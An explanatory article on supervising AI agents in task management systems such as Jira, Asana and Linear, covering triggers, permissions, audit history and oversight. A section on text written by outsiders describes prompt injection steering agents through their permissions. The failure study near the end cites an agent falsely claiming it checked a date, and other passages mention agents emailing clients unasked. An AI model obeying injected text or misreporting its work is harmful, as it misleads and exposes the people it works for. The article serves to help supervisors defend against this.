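# Autonomous AI agents in task management systems and the skills needed to supervise them

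## What it means to assign a task to an AI agent

A task management system is software in which a team records its tasks, who is responsible for each one, its progress and what people have said about it. Jira, Asana, Linear and monday.com are widely used examples. Each recorded task is a work item, also called a ticket, issue, card or task, depending on the product. It has a title, a description, a status such as "to do" or "in progress", a comment thread and a change history. Many teams arrange their work items on a board with a column for each status, and drag each item to the next column as the work progresses.

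Every work item has an assignee field, which names whoever is supposed to do the work. The assignee used to be a person, but since 2024 the makers of these systems have been adding AI agents, and a user can now assign a work item to an agent with the same few clicks. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) uses much the same definition for agents that write software, and excludes AI that only completes a line of code as the programmer types it.

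Assigning a task to an AI agent is delegation, which means giving the agent the authority to carry out the task on a person's behalf, with some choice in how to do it. The person who delegates the task and answers for the result is the supervisor, whatever their job title. A marketing coordinator who asks an agent to draft a document is a supervisor in this sense, even if no people report to them.

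Makers of task management systems disagree about what the assignee field should show when an agent works on an issue. Senthil Nathan, in *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK*, recalls that Linear sometimes showed an agent with dozens of issues and no sign of who was behind them. Linear split the field so that people can assign an issue only to a human and delegate it only to an agent. Every issue that an agent works on therefore also shows the person accountable for it. Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)* state, "An agent cannot be held accountable." Atlassian, which makes Jira, shows the agent as an assignee like any other and writes of agents becoming "accountable members of the team". Linear's approach is better because nobody can discipline an agent or make it repair the damage, so a colleague who objects to what an agent is doing needs a person to talk to.

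### Rules, chat assistants and agents

Task management systems had automation long before they had agents. An automation rule takes a fixed action whenever a condition is met, such as assigning a task to the company lawyer when it enters the "legal review" section. The rule's author chooses both the condition and the action in advance. If a request arrives with half its information missing, the rule still sends it on unless the author planned for that case.

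A chat assistant is more flexible, but if it only answers, the user still has to act on the answer. Someone who asks for a summary, for example, has to read it, copy it into the work item and decide what happens next. Atlassian complains that most agent work also happens in one-off chats and never gets back to the place where the team coordinates its work. Asana makes a similar distinction when selling its agents, which it calls AI Teammates. It says that users assign work to them as they would to a colleague, and that the agents act inside the project, with points for people to review their work.

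People combine these kinds of software. A rule can start an agent. Asana suggests using its automation product, AI Studio, to collect and sort incoming requests, and then an agent for the part that takes judgment. A chat window can also have an agent behind it. Adobe's *Fourth Quarter 2026 AI enhancements* (2026) describes a chat panel inside Workfront, Adobe's work management system, where the user states a goal in plain language and the software plans the work, carries it out across several programs and returns the result for approval. Whether software is an agent therefore depends on whether it chooses actions and carries them out, not on whether it has a chat window.

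### One task from request to closure

A campaign brief is a good example because it is ordinary office work and the vendors describe it in detail. The brief tells designers and writers a marketing campaign's purpose and audience, what they have to produce and by when. Most of the steps below come from Asana's account of how its head of creative operations, Aubrey Rogers, uses an agent for campaign briefs. The planning and sign-off steps come from Asana's account of another agent, which drafts help articles. Both accounts are promotional, so they show the process going well.

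The event that starts an agent is called a trigger, and here the trigger is an assignment. Rogers creates a task, attaches the transcript of the kickoff meeting and the slides on how the company will sell the product, and assigns the task to the agent. When setting up the agent, Rogers had already given it a guide to the company's tone of voice and the template that every brief has to follow.

The agent then gathers context. It reads the task and the attachments, and it can look up past campaigns, templates and the team's goals. Jira's agents work similarly. According to Atlassian's *Collaborate on work items with AI agents*, an agent uses the work item's summary and description, and may also use its comments, its attachments and other work items on the same site. The use of other work items matters to a supervisor because an outdated brief from last year can shape this year's, even if nobody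 attached it.

The help-article agent next plans its work. It breaks the assignment into subtasks, such as reviewing the style guide, drafting the text and picking the product images, then posts an outline and a timeline as a comment and tags the person who made the request. It starts drafting once that person approves the plan. This is an approval gate, a point where the agent must wait for a person's consent before continuing.

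The agent drafts by making tool calls. A tool call is a request from the model to another program, for example to search a project, open a file, create a document or post a comment. The agent uses a series of these calls to sort the raw material into the template's sections and produce a full draft with messages, deliverables, channels and milestones.

The agent reports problems as it works. If nobody decided at the kickoff meeting how to measure the campaign's success, or if the timeline is incomplete, the agent flags the gap, creates follow-up tasks for the colleagues who should have the answers, and tags them in the project. Anyone involved in the campaign can reply to the agent, not only Rogers.

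The output is a Google document. In the help-article version, the agent links the draft in the original task and tags the reviewers. They comment and the agent revises until every reviewer is satisfied. The agent then closes its subtasks and links the final version, which people can keep editing.

Asana says this saves a great deal of time, but its estimates vary. The account's title describes same-day briefs instead of a week's wait, while the text says "minutes". In *How Asana built AI Teammates on Claude Opus 4.6*, an interview published by Anthropic, which supplies the language model, Asana's product chief Arnab Bose says that days of back-and-forth become "a fifteen-minute review cycle". None of these figures is accompanied by a measure of the briefs' quality or of what a reviewer can catch in fifteen minutes.

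Bose also says agents should be "autonomous on execution, but humans own the decisions." That is sensible, but the brief shows that execution and decisions can be hard to separate. If the slides give one launch date and the meeting transcript another, choosing between them is both part of writing the draft and a decision. The agent can flag the conflict and leave the choice to a human. But if it uses one date without mentioning the conflict, it has made the decision itself, and the reviewer will find out only by checking the brief against the sources.

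Asana's agents can mark a task complete themselves, so a person may not have looked at a task that is marked complete. In Jira, only the person who started the agent can see its output at first. When that person presses "Publish", Jira completes the agent's task but does not share the output. To share it with the team, the person has to turn it into a comment separately.

### The loop and the session

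All these steps follow one simple procedure. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the model proposes an action, a surrounding program called a harness carries it out through tools and returns an observation, and the model uses that observation to propose the next action. The loop repeats until the agent submits the work or something stops it. The description concerns coding agents, but it also fits the brief. The model proposes a search for last spring's campaign, the harness runs it and returns the results, the model proposes opening the second result, and so on, perhaps for dozens of rounds.

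An agent can handle a request that no rule covers because nobody has to write down the sequence of steps in advance. It is also harder to predict, because each action depends on the result of the previous one, so a misreading in the third round can affect everything after it. What looks like a single agent may also be several. Bose says that Asana's agents have a top-level agent that coordinates the others, which work under it on different models.

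A supervisor sees only the task management system's summary of the loop. In Linear, for example, each mention or delegation opens an agent session, which is the record of one run. Senthil Nathan lists four states for a session: waiting for input, actively working, completed or errored. Linear introduced sessions after agents responded inconsistently under an earlier, looser arrangement. It had only notified agents of mentions and assignments and left the rest to their developers. Some agents answered with an emoji, some with a comment and some not at all.

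Linear's current technical documentation, *Developing the Agent Interaction*, lists six session states, including two additions, "pending" and "stale". A session becomes stale after about 30 minutes without activity from the agent, and it recovers if the agent becomes active again. The agent must also respond within ten seconds of the session opening, or users will see it marked as unresponsive.

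The agent reports its progress in activities, of which there are five types:

- a thought, which is an internal note
- an action, which describes a tool call and sometimes its result
- an elicitation, which asks the user for clarification or confirmation
- a response, which delivers the result
- an error

For the brief, "searched the spring campaign" would be an action and "which launch date is right?" would be an elicitation. The session would then wait for input until someone answered.

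Linear sets the state of the session automatically from the agent's latest activity, so "complete" means only that the agent has sent what it presents as a final result. The result may still be wrong or unread. An agent can also display a checklist while it works, a feature Linear still labels a preview. The checklist calls for the same caution because the agent writes it, ticks off the items and may add or remove steps along the way.

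The work item also has its own status. Linear asks developers to have the agent move the issue to a "started" status when it begins work. A colleague looking at the board will therefore see work in progress whether the agent is busy or waiting for an answer, and will have to open the session to find out which.

### What starts an agent

Assignment is the trigger most people think of, but there are many others. The table sets out those that the three companies describe.

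| Trigger | Jira | Asana | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over the work item | Yes | Yes | Yes, as delegation; a person stays the assignee |
| Mention in a comment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Further comment or message | None listed | Yes, if the agent is a collaborator on the task and the comment addresses it | Yes, within an open session |
| Change of status or column | Yes, through a workflow transition or a board column | Yes, through a rule; changes to work on which the agent collaborates can also start it | None listed |
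| Form or schedule | None listed | Forms, recurring tasks and follow-ups that the agent schedules itself | None listed |
| The agent's own software | None listed | None listed | Yes, a developer can have the agent open a session unasked |

In the first two rows, somebody looks at a particular work item, decides that an agent should handle it and usually says briefly what they want. A change of status involves none of these steps.

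In Jira, a workflow is the set of statuses a work item passes through, and a transition is the move from one to the next. An administrator can attach an agent to a transition, along with an optional standing prompt. Atlassian warns that the agent then starts when "any team member" moves a work item to that status. An agent attached to a board column also starts when anyone moves work into that column.

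Suppose that in March an administrator sets up a brief-writing agent to run whenever a card enters the column "Ready for brief". In June a new colleague tidies the board and drags six old cards into that column, meaning only that their kickoff meetings have taken place. This starts six agent runs that nobody consciously asked for. The administrator set the general rule months ago and has never seen these cards, and the colleague only meant to file them.

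When moving a work item in Jira starts an agent, only the person who moved it can interact with the agent directly. Everyone else with access to the item can see only that an agent is working. A colleague who was tidying the board may therefore become the agent's supervisor without knowing it, and nobody else can answer its questions or read its drafts. Each run also uses credits from the organization's allowance.

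An agent that starts from a column also gets less instruction than one that a person mentions, because no one has written a comment for it. It has only the administrator's standing prompt and the card's contents, which were probably written for colleagues who already knew the background.

In Asana, too, an agent can run without a person deliberately starting it. Once the agent is a collaborator on a task or project, someone can trigger it again by completing a task or changing an important field, and it then decides what follow-up is needed. If a user asks an agent to check back, it can schedule its own next run, say for Friday at nine. These features spare a team with dozens of routine requests a week from starting every run by hand, but a supervisor has to know which columns, rules, forms and schedules have agents attached. They also need to know whose access rights such a run uses, since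 the person who triggered it and the person who set it up may have very different ones.

### How the products reached this point

Asana announced its "AI teammates" on 5 June 2024, in a test version for selected corporate customers (Asana, 2024). The announcement already described agents that sorted incoming requests, chased missing information and assigned work to specific people. Asana introduced a chat interface on the same day.

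Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines and SDK*, published in July 2025, introduced delegation, sessions and the activity feed. It paired the guidelines with a preview of a software development kit (SDK), a set of ready-made parts that programmers use to put them into effect. The guidelines require an agent to disclose that it is an agent and to step back immediately when someone asks it to.

Jira followed with an open beta on 25 February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian embeds agents into Jira and embraces MCP for third-party integrations* (2026) quotes Atlassian executive Sanchan Saxena calling the change "a natural evolution of a chat interface to an agentic interface." Saxena said customers already had plenty of agents but now struggled to track which agent was doing what. Atlassian made the feature generally available later that year at its Team '26 conference in Anaheim, with support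 for outside agents such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor (Atlassian, 2026).

By then the idea had spread across the industry. Asana launched 21 ready-made agents on 17 March 2026 (Asana, 2026). In May, monday.com relaunched its whole product around people and agents working together. In June, Asana added more than ten integrations, including Gmail, Slack and HubSpot (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Adobe began rolling out its Workfront agent to all customers on 22 October.

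*Asana AI Teammates Now Act Inside 10 Enterprise Tools* (Cross, 2026) reports that Asana's release of 21 October 2026 lets its agents act directly inside Google Drive, OneDrive, Gmail, Outlook Mail, Google and Microsoft calendars, Slack, Microsoft Teams, Canva and HubSpot, without sending the user back through Asana. This makes the agents harder to supervise. If an agent posts a foolish comment on a work item, the team can see it and delete it, but an email to a customer is harder to take back, and the person watching the board may not see it being sent.

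### What teams use agents for

Software teams were early users. Linear reports that developers have built agents that write requirements, scope projects, test software, fix bugs and build features. Uses in other departments now look just as varied. Asana's 21 ready-made agents include a status reporter, a vendor evaluator, a bug investigator and a compliance specialist that checks tasks and attachments against security standards. Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026) lists roles such as content writer, work intake specialist and campaign analyst.

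The jobs monday.com has mapped out for agents range from sorting IT tickets to preparing briefings for executives. *How monday.com transformed its platform into an agent-first product* (Todorova, 2026) describes a résumé screener that scores job applications, picks the top candidates and sends the rejections. Sending a rejection is a much more consequential task to delegate than writing a first draft. The range of jobs gives little indication of how many customers hand them over to agents.

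Todorova also describes a campaign in which several agents work in sequence. One turns the marketers' notes into a structured brief. A second builds a web page from the approved brief. A third checks the page against brand guidelines and legal standards and flags anything that needs human review. The marketing manager then makes a single decision, whether to publish or refine. Software does much more of the checking here than in Asana's help-article routine, where a person approves the outline before drafting starts and reviewers go through every version.

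Some customers report large savings. Human-I-T, a nonprofit that processes hundreds of devices a day, uses an agent to check the technical details in its records for more than 14 hours daily. In a testimonial that Asana chose for its launch announcement, Human-I-T's IT manager says that manual review has fallen from two hours to 30 minutes and that a whole class of data errors has disappeared. This use is believable because the task is narrow and repetitive, and someone can check the results against the devices.

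Vendors' overall figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Asana says that customers in its test programme, which included more than 200 organizations, gave 93% of agents full editing rights, and it describes this as "deep trust". People choose broad settings for many reasons, including convenience, so the figure can't show that the agents deserved that trust. Asana also says that teams finished work twice as fast, but doesn't say what it compared them with.

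Activity counts have a similar weakness. Todorova reports more than 5 million interactions with agents on monday.com since May 2026, and Atlassian (2026) reports a sevenfold rise in "agentic automations" over six months. An interaction might be a finished project or a one-word reply, so these numbers show little beyond growing use.

Many agents connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Atlassian told SiliconANGLE that nearly a third of its customers' agentic operations over MCP are writes, meaning that the agent creates or changes something instead of looking it up.

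ITPro's *Asana wants every enterprise to have an AI ‘chief of staff’* reports Asana's finding that 75% of knowledge workers use AI in daily tasks, but only 5% of companies see "meaningful" gains in productivity. Asana released these figures alongside a product it offers as the solution, so it had a motive to make the gap look wide, though elsewhere it has a motive to make the gains look large.

Agents can also assign tasks to people. The brief-writing agent gives colleagues follow-up tasks, and Asana Dash, the "chief of staff" tool in ITPro's report, can assign actions to human workers or to other agents. An Asana agent can assign a task on its own to someone who already has access to it, but otherwise it must ask the user it is running for. Even so, people may find work on their task lists that no human decided to give them, which has legal consequences for employers in some places.

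### Four forms of oversight

Supervising an agent takes more than reading the finished document. From interviews with experienced developers, Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand ("a priori control"), joint planning ("co-planning"), real-time monitoring, and review afterwards ("post hoc review").

All four apply to the campaign brief. Rogers sets limits beforehand by choosing which projects the agent may read and giving it a template to follow. In joint planning, the agent posts an outline and a person corrects it before drafting begins. Monitoring means following the session while the agent works and stepping in if it goes wrong. Review afterwards means checking the finished brief against the slides and the transcript.

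The researchers admit that the boundaries between the activities are somewhat artificial. They asked developers about their work before, during and after a run, so the answers were bound to follow that order. They also debated whether setting limits and joint planning were one activity, but kept them separate because configuring an agent in advance differs from steering it through a particular task.

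*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) divides the supervision of coding agents differently, into monitoring, review, teaching (redirecting the agent with further instructions) and manual fixes (repairs that developers make themselves). This scheme usefully includes correcting faults as well as finding them. It covers less of what happens before the agent starts, and in a task management system people do a lot of work at that stage, such as granting access, attaching a rule to a column and writing a description.

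A person who assigns a brief can use all four forms. When a careless trigger starts the agent, such as somebody dragging a card across a board, there may be no joint planning, and nobody is likely to be monitoring a run they don't know about. That leaves the limits someone set beforehand and whatever review the output gets before people start using it.

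## Whose permissions the agent uses and what record it leaves

Every task management system uses permissions to control what each user can open and change. When an agent searches for last spring's campaign, the system must check the permissions of the person who started the agent, those of the agent's own account, or both before it returns anything. Jira, Linear and Asana each do this differently, and the choice affects what the agent can read and sometimes whose name appears in the history.

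### Three designs

In Jira, an agent normally has the permissions of the person using it. Atlassian's own agents, which are part of its AI product Rovo, act on behalf of whoever interacts with them, according to the company's *Rovo agent permissions and governance*. A Rovo agent can't tell a user anything about a page the user can't view, and it can't comment on or delete a page unless the user can.

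Giving an agent the same permissions as the person using it takes little setup, and it stops a new employee from using an agent to read the salary file. But an agent working for a director can reach everything the director can, which is far more than it needs for a task like writing a campaign brief. The agent's owner can limit this access by removing tools or by writing limits into the agent's instructions. Removing a tool is the stronger measure, because an agent with no tool for deleting pages can't delete one, whereas an instruction works only if the model follows it. By default, anyone in the organization can create a Rovo agent and everyone can use it, so a supervisor may never have met the person who set those limits.

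According to Senthil Nathan, installing an agent in Linear creates a dedicated user account with its own access token, a digital key that grants limited access. The agent's developer requests scopes, which determine what the agent can do, such as appear in the assignment menu or respond to mentions. The person installing the agent chooses its team access, and so whose issues it can reach. An administrator can change the team access at any time, according to Linear's *Assign and delegate issues*.

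Neither limit depends on who delegates the work. The agent gets no extra permissions when a director uses it, which is an advantage over Jira's design, but it also keeps all its permissions when an intern uses it. If the agent has access to a team whose issues the intern can't open, the intern may be able to learn about them by asking the agent. Linear passes on who triggered each session, so the agent's developer could guard against this, but a supervisor can't tell from the board whether the developer did.

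An Asana AI Teammate also has its own access. According to Asana's *Understanding access control, memories, integrations, and approvals for AI Teammates and Dash*, a Teammate can see public tasks and projects from the start, but someone has to add it to private ones. It can be an editor, a commenter or a viewer. When someone triggers it, it can use only what both it and that person can access.

Under this rule, the agent can use only the items that both it and the person who triggered it can access.

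Suppose a company has one public project, Website, and three private ones, Spring Campaign, Pricing and Hiring. The agent is a member of Spring Campaign and Pricing. Hannah, who runs marketing campaigns, is a member of Spring Campaign and Hiring. So A = {Website, Spring Campaign, Pricing}, P = {Website, Spring Campaign, Hiring} and A ∩ P = {Website, Spring Campaign}. The table shows what an agent working for Hannah could use under each design.

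| Project | Agent's own access | Hannah's access | Jira's design | Linear's design | Asana's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spring Campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pricing | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hiring | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If Hannah's colleague Tom works on Pricing but not on the campaign, the same Asana agent can use Website and Pricing for him, so Hannah and Tom can get different answers to the same question. If a brief comes back with gaps, the person who requested it should check whether the missing material is in a project they can't open.

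Asana's rule is the strictest of the three because an intersection can't be larger than either of its sets. Asana's *AI Agents Built for Teams* (2026) says a team can safely give an agent broad access because nobody can use the agent to see more than they already could. This is true of the person asking, but other people who read the answer may see information they don't have permission to access.

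Atlassian is also moving toward separate accounts for agents. An administrator can give a particular agent access to apps and groups, and can set defaults for all future agents (Atlassian, *Manage agents in your organization*). In October 2026 Atlassian announced the Agentic Multiplayer Protocol (AMP), a set of rules for how agents work with teams across its products. Under AMP an agent can either "Run as User" or use a dedicated service account (Atlassian, 2026). Administrators assign each agent's identity, including its authority and scope (Dotson, 2026, *Atlassian lays groundwork for humans and AI agents to work*). Two agents on the same Jira board may therefore follow different rules.

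### When an agent runs on someone else's permissions

Jira's automation rules are the main exception to its usual design. *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook*, an entry in Atlassian's public issue tracker, describes a case a customer could reproduce. An administrator restricts a page in Confluence, Atlassian's document product, to certain people. Someone then builds a rule that runs a Rovo agent and posts its answer as a comment, and sets the rule to act as the user who triggered it. When an employee without access to the page triggers the rule, the comment includes a link to the page. The employee can't open the link but now knows the page exists.

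If the same employee asks the same agent in a chat, the restricted page doesn't come up. In a rule, the agent always uses the permissions of the "connection user", the person whose account connects the agent to the rule. Atlassian replied to the original bug report that this was intended, because rules have to run when no user is present, for example on a schedule. It then turned the report into a feature request.

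A rule that posts what the agent has read can reveal more than a link does. Zimmerman (2026), in *Discussing governance for Rovo agents within Automation flows*, describes a rule that has an agent find tickets similar to a new one. If the person who connected the rule can see most of the company's projects, the agent searches all of those projects, and the rule posts the results where people with much narrower access can read them. Wallace Chen, an Atlassian employee, agreed that the default setup carries this risk.

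Another participant in that discussion proposed that a comment should look different to each reader, depending on what that reader may see. Chen answered that Jira stores a comment as fixed text and checks only whether a reader may open the work item. To hide parts of a comment, Jira would have to track where every sentence came from. Chen recommended giving the agent its own account with access only to what the rule needs. The other participant worried that large companies would have to manage hundreds of extra accounts. That is a lot of work, but a company can limit it by starting with the rules that post where many people can read.

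Agents attached to workflow transitions seem to follow Jira's ordinary design, in which an agent acts on behalf of the person who interacts with it. Atlassian's *How to Set Up Multi-Agent Orchestration in Jira* repeats this rule in answer to a question about agents that start automatically. So when the colleague tidied the board by dragging six old cards, the agents would have used that colleague's permissions. If an automation rule had started them, they would have used the permissions of whoever connected the rule. It is hard to tell from the board which has happened. In Slack, Rovo sometimes acts through a bot's account when it should use the account of the person asking, a bug recorded in Atlassian's *When performing an action via Slack channel*.

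Asana's intersection leaves a similar gap because it doesn't check who can read the reply. Suppose Hannah mentions the agent on a Website task and asks what the spring campaign will cost. The agent can answer because it and Hannah both have access to Spring Campaign, but everyone who can open the Website task can read the reply, even if they can't open Spring Campaign. To prevent this, the agent would have to draw only on A ∩ P ∩ R, where R is the set of items that every reader can open. Asana leaves this check to users and advises them to think about the audience before they ask.

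When an Asana agent uses an outside tool, it normally works through the account of the person who triggered it, so it can't open an email or file that the person couldn't. But a person who authorizes a tool for one Teammate authorizes it for all of their Teammates. If Hannah connects Gmail so that the brief-writing agent can read one thread, a status-reporting agent can use her Gmail too. For SharePoint and OneDrive, Asana writes that the agent uses the credentials of "collaborating users on the task", which could include someone other than the person who started the run.

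### What an agent remembers

An Asana agent can also carry information from one project to another. After working on a task or reading a document, it may store a memory, a short piece of text linked to the item it concerns. Asana says it chose plain text partly to see how far simple notes and frequent corrections could go, and that plain text also lets users read what the agent has stored.

An agent that remembers instructions spares people from repeating them, but it can apply an old decision where it doesn't belong. Suppose Hannah tells the agent to leave the lawyer off the spring brief because the lawyer has already approved the text. If the agent stores this as a general preference, it may leave the lawyer off the autumn brief too. No permission check would catch the mistake, since Hannah has access to both projects.

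Tom might not be able to find the cause either, because Asana hides a memory from anyone who can't open the task it came from, even people who otherwise have full access to the agent. He could review the autumn brief and notice that the lawyer is missing, but be unable to see the note that caused this. Asana's rule protects the private task, but it makes the agent's behavior harder for some colleagues to explain.

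An agent removed from a project also loses the memories tied to that project, including useful corrections. After an administrator tightens access, the agent may therefore repeat a mistake that someone had already corrected. Standing instructions are safer in the guidance document that the team gives the agent than in its memory.

Dotson reports that Rovo Work, a Rovo mode for long tasks, can look up how to do an unfamiliar job and, for advanced users, generate custom skills as it works. For example, when a product manager asked for an Instagram video, Rovo researched the format and obtained video tools. A supervisor who lets Rovo generate skills should find out where they are stored and whether other people's tasks will use them.

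### Whose name the history shows

An agent can use a person's permissions without recording its changes under that person's name, but in Jira the two have gone together. Atlassian's *When a Rovo agent updates a Jira issue*, request number AUTO-2432 in the same tracker, describes a user who asks a Rovo agent to change a work item's story points, an estimate of effort, from 5 to 3. The user accepts the change, and the history then records that the user updated the story points. The entry looks the same as one for an edit made by hand. The same happens with custom agents that have their own names.

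The requested entry would name both the agent and the user, as in "Rovo Agent updated Story Points from 5 to 3 on behalf of [User]". Only the record would change, and the agent would still use the person's permissions. Jira already has a precedent in its automation product, which appears under its own name.

Leaving the agent's name out of the history matters when something goes wrong. Suppose a team finds that a dozen estimates have been halved. If a colleague made the changes by hand, the team can ask why, but if an agent made them, the team should check everything else it worked on that week for the same error. The team may not think to do this if the history shows only the colleague's name.

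In July 2026, AUTO-2432 had three votes and listed no workaround. Atlassian promised "a full audit trail of every action taken" when it announced AMP in October, but it is unclear whether this changes the history that ordinary users see on a work item. An audit trail that only administrators can open would help with an investigation, but not a colleague wondering about an odd edit.

In March, the consultant Rebekka Heilmann reported that Jira's organization-wide administrative log showed when someone had invoked an agent but not what the agent had then done. Heilmann was answering a question from Freeman (2026), in *Does JIRA store ROVO as a User in the History?* Atlassian lists chats started and agents created, updated or deleted among the events that this log covers. An administrator could compare the time of a chat with the time of an edit to infer whether the agent made the edit, but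 that is guesswork if the person was also working by hand.

Heilmann also pointed out that when an automation rule passes on an agent's answer, the history shows the account the rule runs under. However, a rule can post comments under the agent's own profile. Heilmann's organization asks staff to mark Rovo's contributions with a robot emoji or the tag "[Rovo]", which is free but depends on people remembering to do it.

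Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, has defended putting the person first. *‘The accountability is with Mike’* (Ang, 2026) quotes him objecting to software that credits an edit to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: "No, it didn't—someone did that." He also wants people to be able to see "who did what when". AUTO-2432's proposed wording would satisfy both wishes, since it names the person who answers for the change and the agent that made it. Leaving out the agent protects nobody and makes the person appear to have typed something they may only have clicked to accept.

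In Linear, the agent acts through its own account, so an issue's activity feed can show that an agent changed the status. The feed also records who delegated the issue and when. Inside Asana, a Teammate also comments under its own name, but in outside tools its actions appear to be those of the person who triggered it. If Hannah triggers a Teammate that emails a customer from her address, the customer can't tell that an agent wrote and sent the email, and neither can a colleague who later searches the mailbox.

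### Private drafts and open logs

Jira and Asana also differ in who can see the agent's work. Atlassian says Jira keeps drafts private until the user shares them so that people can explore ideas first. In Asana, colleagues can see the agent's results on any task they have access to, and users can open an action log that lists the tasks the agent created, comments it posted, searches it ran and items it changed.

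Keeping the agent's draft private in Jira spares people embarrassment and also protects confidential information. The agent may have used material that its user can read but the rest of the team can't, so the user can remove a confidential figure before the team sees it. Privacy also keeps a wrong answer from spreading before anyone has looked at it. However, a colleague who knows the right launch date can't correct the draft early, and two people may unknowingly ask for the same analysis. Once the finished comment appears, the team can't see which sources the agent opened to write it.

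Everyone on an Asana task can see what the agent is doing, so the designer, the engineer and the project manager can all correct it while it works. They can also see rough drafts and sometimes confidential details. When ten people can see a log, each may assume that another has read it, so this visibility helps only if someone is assigned to read the log.

A log is also better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own explanation. Asana says that users can ask an agent why it did something and that it will answer from the context it used for the decision. But the model writes that answer afterwards and can leave things out or get them wrong. If an agent says it consulted the pricing project but the log shows no such search, the supervisor should believe the log.

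The difference between the products is narrowing. When Atlassian launched agents in Jira, it described the exchange that follows a mention in a comment as open to everyone with permission to see the work item, whereas its current instructions describe private sessions. AMP goes further by showing agents alongside people on shared canvases and whiteboards, and by connecting agent sessions on developers' laptops to Jira boards so that the whole team can see them. A supervisor who relies on private drafts should check that they are still private.

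### Who answers for the work

Atlassian's leaders agree with Linear that an agent can't be held accountable, even though Atlassian calls agents "accountable members of the team." In Techzine's *Atlassian geeft Jira en Rovo Agents een agentic upgrade*, a Dutch report on the February launch, Atlassian executive Sanchan Saxena insists that the human always has final responsibility, but concedes that keeping clear who is responsible for what could become a challenge as the number of agents grows. Cannon-Brookes told Ang that accountability "has to be with the end user, ultimately." The difference in wording therefore matters only where it changes what people see and do.

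One such place is the person's own task list. In Linear, an issue that Hannah delegates stays among her issues, and she keeps getting notifications about it. If a Jira team treats the agent as the assignee and names no person beside it, the item may appear on nobody's list, and a finished draft can wait for days. Atlassian's current instructions show an agent next to a human assignee, so a Jira team can keep a person on the item, as Linear does. But the team has to make this a habit, because the steps for adding an agent don't include naming a person.

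A colleague's objection can also reach the wrong person in Jira. If the item names someone other than the person who started the agent, the colleague may complain to someone who can't give the agent new instructions.

Linear's triage rules, which sort incoming issues, can set an assignee and delegate the issue to an agent in the same step. The assignee may first learn of the work from a notification, and someone with forty such issues can't look closely at each one. The assignee field then identifies someone to blame without ensuring that they had the time or knowledge to supervise. It also doesn't settle whether an employer can hold them legally responsible.

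The other principles in Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines* are meant to help the responsible person supervise the agent. Linear wants an agent to use the same actions as a human user and to let people inspect its reasoning, tool calls and prompts. Linear can mark every agent with a badge in its menus, but the agent's developer decides what the agent reports, so how much of the reasoning a supervisor can inspect depends more on the developer.

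### Text written by outsiders

Some of the text an agent must read to do its work comes from people outside the company, such as a customer's request form, a supplier's attachment or a job applicant's résumé. If the text contains something worded as an instruction, the agent may follow it as though its supervisor had written it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The outsider doesn't need a password, because the agent already has permission to act.

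The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains why prompt injection works in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one text, with no reliable boundary between them. The centre warns that developers may never eliminate this weakness and advises them to limit the harm an attack could do instead of relying on the model to recognize one.

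An agent's permissions limit what a planted instruction can make it do. An agent following such an instruction would normally have the permissions of the person who started it in Jira, those of its own account in Linear, and only those the two share in Asana. Even the shared permissions can be broad if a senior manager starts an agent that belongs to many projects. The risk is greatest when one agent reads text from outsiders, has access to confidential projects and can send messages outside the company. An agent that sorts customer requests has to read text from outsiders, but it can often do its job without access to confidential projects or the ability to send messages outside the company.

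Misleading text can come from outside the work item that the supervisor assigned. A Jira agent may use other work items on the site, and an Asana agent can read emails and web pages. If an agent stores a misleading passage as a memory, the passage could also affect later tasks. Where the history shows only a person's name, an action that an outsider caused will look like that person's own.

### Before the first assignment

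A supervisor can find out most of what they need in about half an hour, using a harmless work item and the help of a colleague with less access:

1. Ask an administrator whose permissions the agent uses when a person assigns it work and when a rule starts it. Ask too which email, file and messaging accounts it can use.
2. Create a private page with invented content. Have the colleague, who can't open the page, ask the agent about it in each way the team plans to use, including any automation rule. If the content or a link comes back, the agent is running on somebody else's permissions.
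3. Ask the agent to change one field, then open the history and see whose name is there.
4. Ask the colleague what they can see of the agent's session, its draft and its action log.
5. Read the agent's memories, if it keeps any, and find out who can correct them.
6. Check whether people outside the company can write text that the agent will read, and what it could send out in response.

The second and third steps are worth repeating after a major update, because all three companies are still changing these features. The supervisor should also arrange for someone to take over during absences. In Jira, that person may need to restart the agent from their own account, and the new run will have their permissions.

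## How delegated tasks go wrong and which failures users notice

An agent can stay within its permissions and still handle a task badly. Suppose Hannah assigns a campaign brief and gets back flat, repetitive text. This is a capability failure, because the agent can't do the work well enough. Now suppose the text is excellent, but the agent has already emailed it to the client, which Hannah didn't want. This is a delegation failure, which means that an agent handles a delegated task in a way the user did not expect or want.

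Capability failures and delegation failures call for different remedies. A better language model may improve the text, but Hannah can only prevent the email by limiting what the agent can send or requiring her approval first. Both failures can also occur in one task. For example, an agent might misread the launch date, which is a capability failure, and then falsely report that it checked the date, which is a delegation failure.

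In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues catalogued delegation failures that users had described, then surveyed 73 experienced users about them. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes one of the agents that users complained about.

### From forum posts to 23 categories

The researchers collected 163,487 posts written by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. One researcher read posts from each community until 15 of them described a delegation failure, and the team sorted these 120 posts into a first list of categories. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 then searched samples of 1%, 5% and 10% of the posts for failures missing from the list. The team reviewed the model's suggestions and stopped when nothing new turned up. This search added six categories, bringing the total to 23. The researchers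 arranged the categories in seven groups and named the resulting taxonomy MANDATE.

The same model then classified the whole collection. A post counted only if its author described a specific incident in which the agent's own behavior was at fault. A failure could count even if the task succeeded. Outages, general complaints and an agent's mere inability to solve a problem did not count. The model found 6,623 failure instances in 4,367 posts, less than 3% of the collection.

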